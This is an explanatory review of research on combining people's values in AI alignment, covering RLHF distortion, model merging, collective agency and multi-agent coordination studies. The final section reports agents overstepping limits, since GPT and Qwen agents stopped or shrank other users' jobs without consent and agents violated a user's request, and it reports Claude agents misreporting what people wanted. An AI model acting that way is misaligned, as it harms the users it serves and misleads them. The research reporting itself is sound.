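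Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much utility a population can lose overall. They define a training method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person chooses x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where a higher β means that choices follow preferences more reliably.

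Suppose β is 5 and a fifth of the population values answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority chooses A over another answer 99% of the time, and the majority, which barely cares, chooses it 38% of the time. Overall, every answer, including A, wins half of its comparisons, so the data look random even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others only 0.08.

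If each person makes only one comparison, no method can find A in such data except by luck. Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can then guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. Instead of scoring answers, it looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. RLHF does worse. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that restriction RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

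A method can do well on average while particular groups lose out. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers gave each training method one simulated comparison per person, then used the ratings to check how well it served six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. For each group, they compared the method's result with the best single mix of coffees for that group.

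Nash learning, which chose one mix for everybody, raised average welfare compared with choosing a coffee at random, but lowered it for several groups. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 under random choice. A method that served different mixes to different groups reduced it to 1.08. Giving people different coffees avoids having to merge their values but, like dividing resources, doesn't work when everyone has to share one decision.

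In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose combining individual preferences explicitly for shared decisions. Citing Harsanyi, they maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities and show how a developer could also limit the harm to any one person or group. This requires estimating each person's utilities, which ordinary RLHF does not do.

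*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three hate-speech classifiers on posts that human annotators had disagreed about. Roughly 70% of the predictions matched the majority's label, and only 30% matched any annotator in the minority. The paper warns that even when a classifier learns each annotator's views separately, averaging its predictions for them can erase the minority views it has learned.

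### Does a value's share of the data set its share of the outcome?

The parties to a merger would want to know that the weights they agreed on determine how the merged agent behaves. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested something similar by controlling how often each of two groups' opinions appeared in the training data. They used survey questions on which the groups' most common answers differed, such as questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. They trained three language models on eleven datasets, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

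On questions that the training data covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples gave one group's answer, a model would tend to give that answer more than 70% of the time. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data. On questions the data didn't cover, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), which used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, also concludes that a model's behavior depends on who gives the feedback and on technical choices, such as how developers handle disagreement.

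Liu and colleagues then tried to remove political preferences they had trained into a model. When they trained it to imitate a balanced set of answers, it returned to roughly equal agreement with both parties, however strong its preference had been. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, balanced data left the preference almost unchanged. The researchers needed data that clearly favored the other party to remove a strong preference. Some training sequences that included a form of reinforcement learning couldn't restore balance with any mixture of data.

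Ngo suggested that values learned early might keep their influence. These results support this for some training methods, though they can be explained without values bargaining or keeping promises. Two developers could therefore use the same mixture of opinions and get different compromises, depending on which methods they used and in what order.

### Averaging networks trained on different rewards

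Another way to combine values is to average whole networks. Researchers start with one model, train copies of it on different rewards, and then average the copies' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed this as a way to serve people with different preferences. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of two copies, the combined model has parameters

λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂.

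Changing λ shifts the model from one reward towards the other without further training. The paper reports that the method efficiently produced Pareto-optimal trade-offs between the rewards on several large-scale tasks.

Averaging parameters differs from maximising an average of the rewards. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two parameters together. One copy has the parameters 1 and 3, and the other has 3 and 1, so both output 3. The averaged network has 2 and 2, so it outputs 4. With real networks, researchers try to avoid this by keeping the copies similar. Two AIs that different developers trained from scratch would have no common starting point, and their parameters might not even correspond, so simple averaging probably couldn't merge them.

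Copies of one model can also interfere with each other when merged. If training one copy for honesty raises a parameter and training another to acquire resources lowers it by the same amount, averaging the copies cancels both changes. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) calls such interference a central challenge. Earlier methods tried to reduce it after training, for example by discarding small changes and choosing one direction for a parameter that some copies had raised and others had lowered. The paper instead trains each copy on a mixture of data weighted towards that copy's specialty, so that the copies are more compatible before merging.

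*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compared averaged models with models trained directly on weighted mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness. Averaging gave a useful range of compromises but didn't reliably reproduce the directly trained models. With 90% of the weight on helpfulness, the averaged model scored well below the directly trained one on helpfulness. The experiment used only one training run for each mixture.

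So averaging doesn't necessarily erase either value, but λ doesn't reliably measure how much of each survives. The scores are also averages over many prompts, so they could miss the loss of a value that matters only in rare situations, such as honesty when a lie would never be discovered. There is less evidence about reinforcement learning, the kind of training most likely to give models goals. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) notes that analyses of model merging have mostly covered models trained on example answers instead.

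### When does a group act as one agent?

A group may behave like a single agent even if its members never agreed to merge. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent when we can predict its behavior by treating it as one rational agent with a goal. The prediction also has to hold after someone intervenes, such as by changing what the members want.

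Jørgensen and colleagues apply this definition to a common design in reinforcement learning. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" predicts will earn a high reward, and the critic tries to make its predictions accurate. Neither part aims at the reward, but they prove that, in a simple one-step case, we can model the pair as one agent that aims at the reward. The pair's goal comes from how the parts are connected and is not a weighted sum of their goals.

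They also measured how well different voting rules turn voters into a collective agent. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary between citizens. The researchers then reduced some citizens' a, as a pollution tax might, and calculated how the votes would change. Finally, they modelled each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form, and trained a neural network to work out how the changes in its citizens' preferences altered that function. If the country really acts as one agent, the model should predict its new pollution level.

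| Voting rule | Prediction error if we assume that pollution stays the same | Error with countries modelled as agents | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility and charges citizens for the losses they cause others. It does so well here because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's own utility, so the country behaves exactly like an agent with that summed utility function. Suppose a country has two citizens, with a equal to 4 and 2, b equal to 1 for both, and d equal to 0. Their utilities add up to 6q − 2q², which is highest when q is 1.5. If a random citizen decides instead, pollution is 2 when the first is chosen and 1 when the second is, so a model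 that predicts 1.5 is wrong every time.

A high score is weak evidence that a group serves its members. A country with the same dictator for every decision would be easy to model as one agent, because it would have the dictator's utility function. Choosing a new dictator at random for each decision gives every citizen an equal chance of being chosen but scores worst. The simulation contained no AI agents, so its main contribution is a method that researchers could use on real groups of them.

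### One agent for everyone, or one each?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested groups of language-model agents whose users had different goals but shared a resource. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that received all the users' requests, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In the main version, the team's agents could message each other.

The tests covered 77 scenarios in four settings. In one, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers competed to get their code tested and merged before a deadline. In a third, a clinic with a full calendar had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. In the last, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three settings.

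| Setting and measure | Model | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Larger teams often failed because few of their agents did anything. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead interfered with each other, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so taking resources from others could raise the group's total.

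Coordinators may have done better than teams partly because a coordinator makes one set of decisions for everyone and sees all the information in one place, not only because it merges values. Some of the remedies suggest that a team can do as well without merging if its members share clear priorities. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, even though each user kept a separate agent. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one, once they knew the release manager's order of priority. Better instructions raised the clinic teams' success rates to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, also higher than their coordinators' rates. In each case, though, the researchers supplied the priorities or procedures, so the agents didn't have to negotiate them.

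The personal-assistant setting tests whether a group respects one member's wish. One user in a group of 4, 8 or 16 makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, or paying more for lodging so that the others pay less. Some of the requests benefit the other users, so this isn't quite a case of a minority opposing a majority. Coordinators honored the request about twice as often as teams did.

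The request often didn't reach the agent completing the order or booking in time. In at least 94% of the runs in which a team completed one, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed it. But that agent could see the message in only 47% to 67% of these runs, depending on the model. When it could, the team honored the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it couldn't. Agents also changed orders in ways that violated the request in about two-thirds to three-quarters of team runs, and Claude agents often made unsupported claims about what people wanted.

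Paliskara and colleagues reran the Claude teams' failed attempts with a check that stopped an agent from completing an order until it had read its messages. The teams honored the request in 73.1% of these reruns with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% in unchanged reruns. Letting only a lead agent complete the order made almost no difference.
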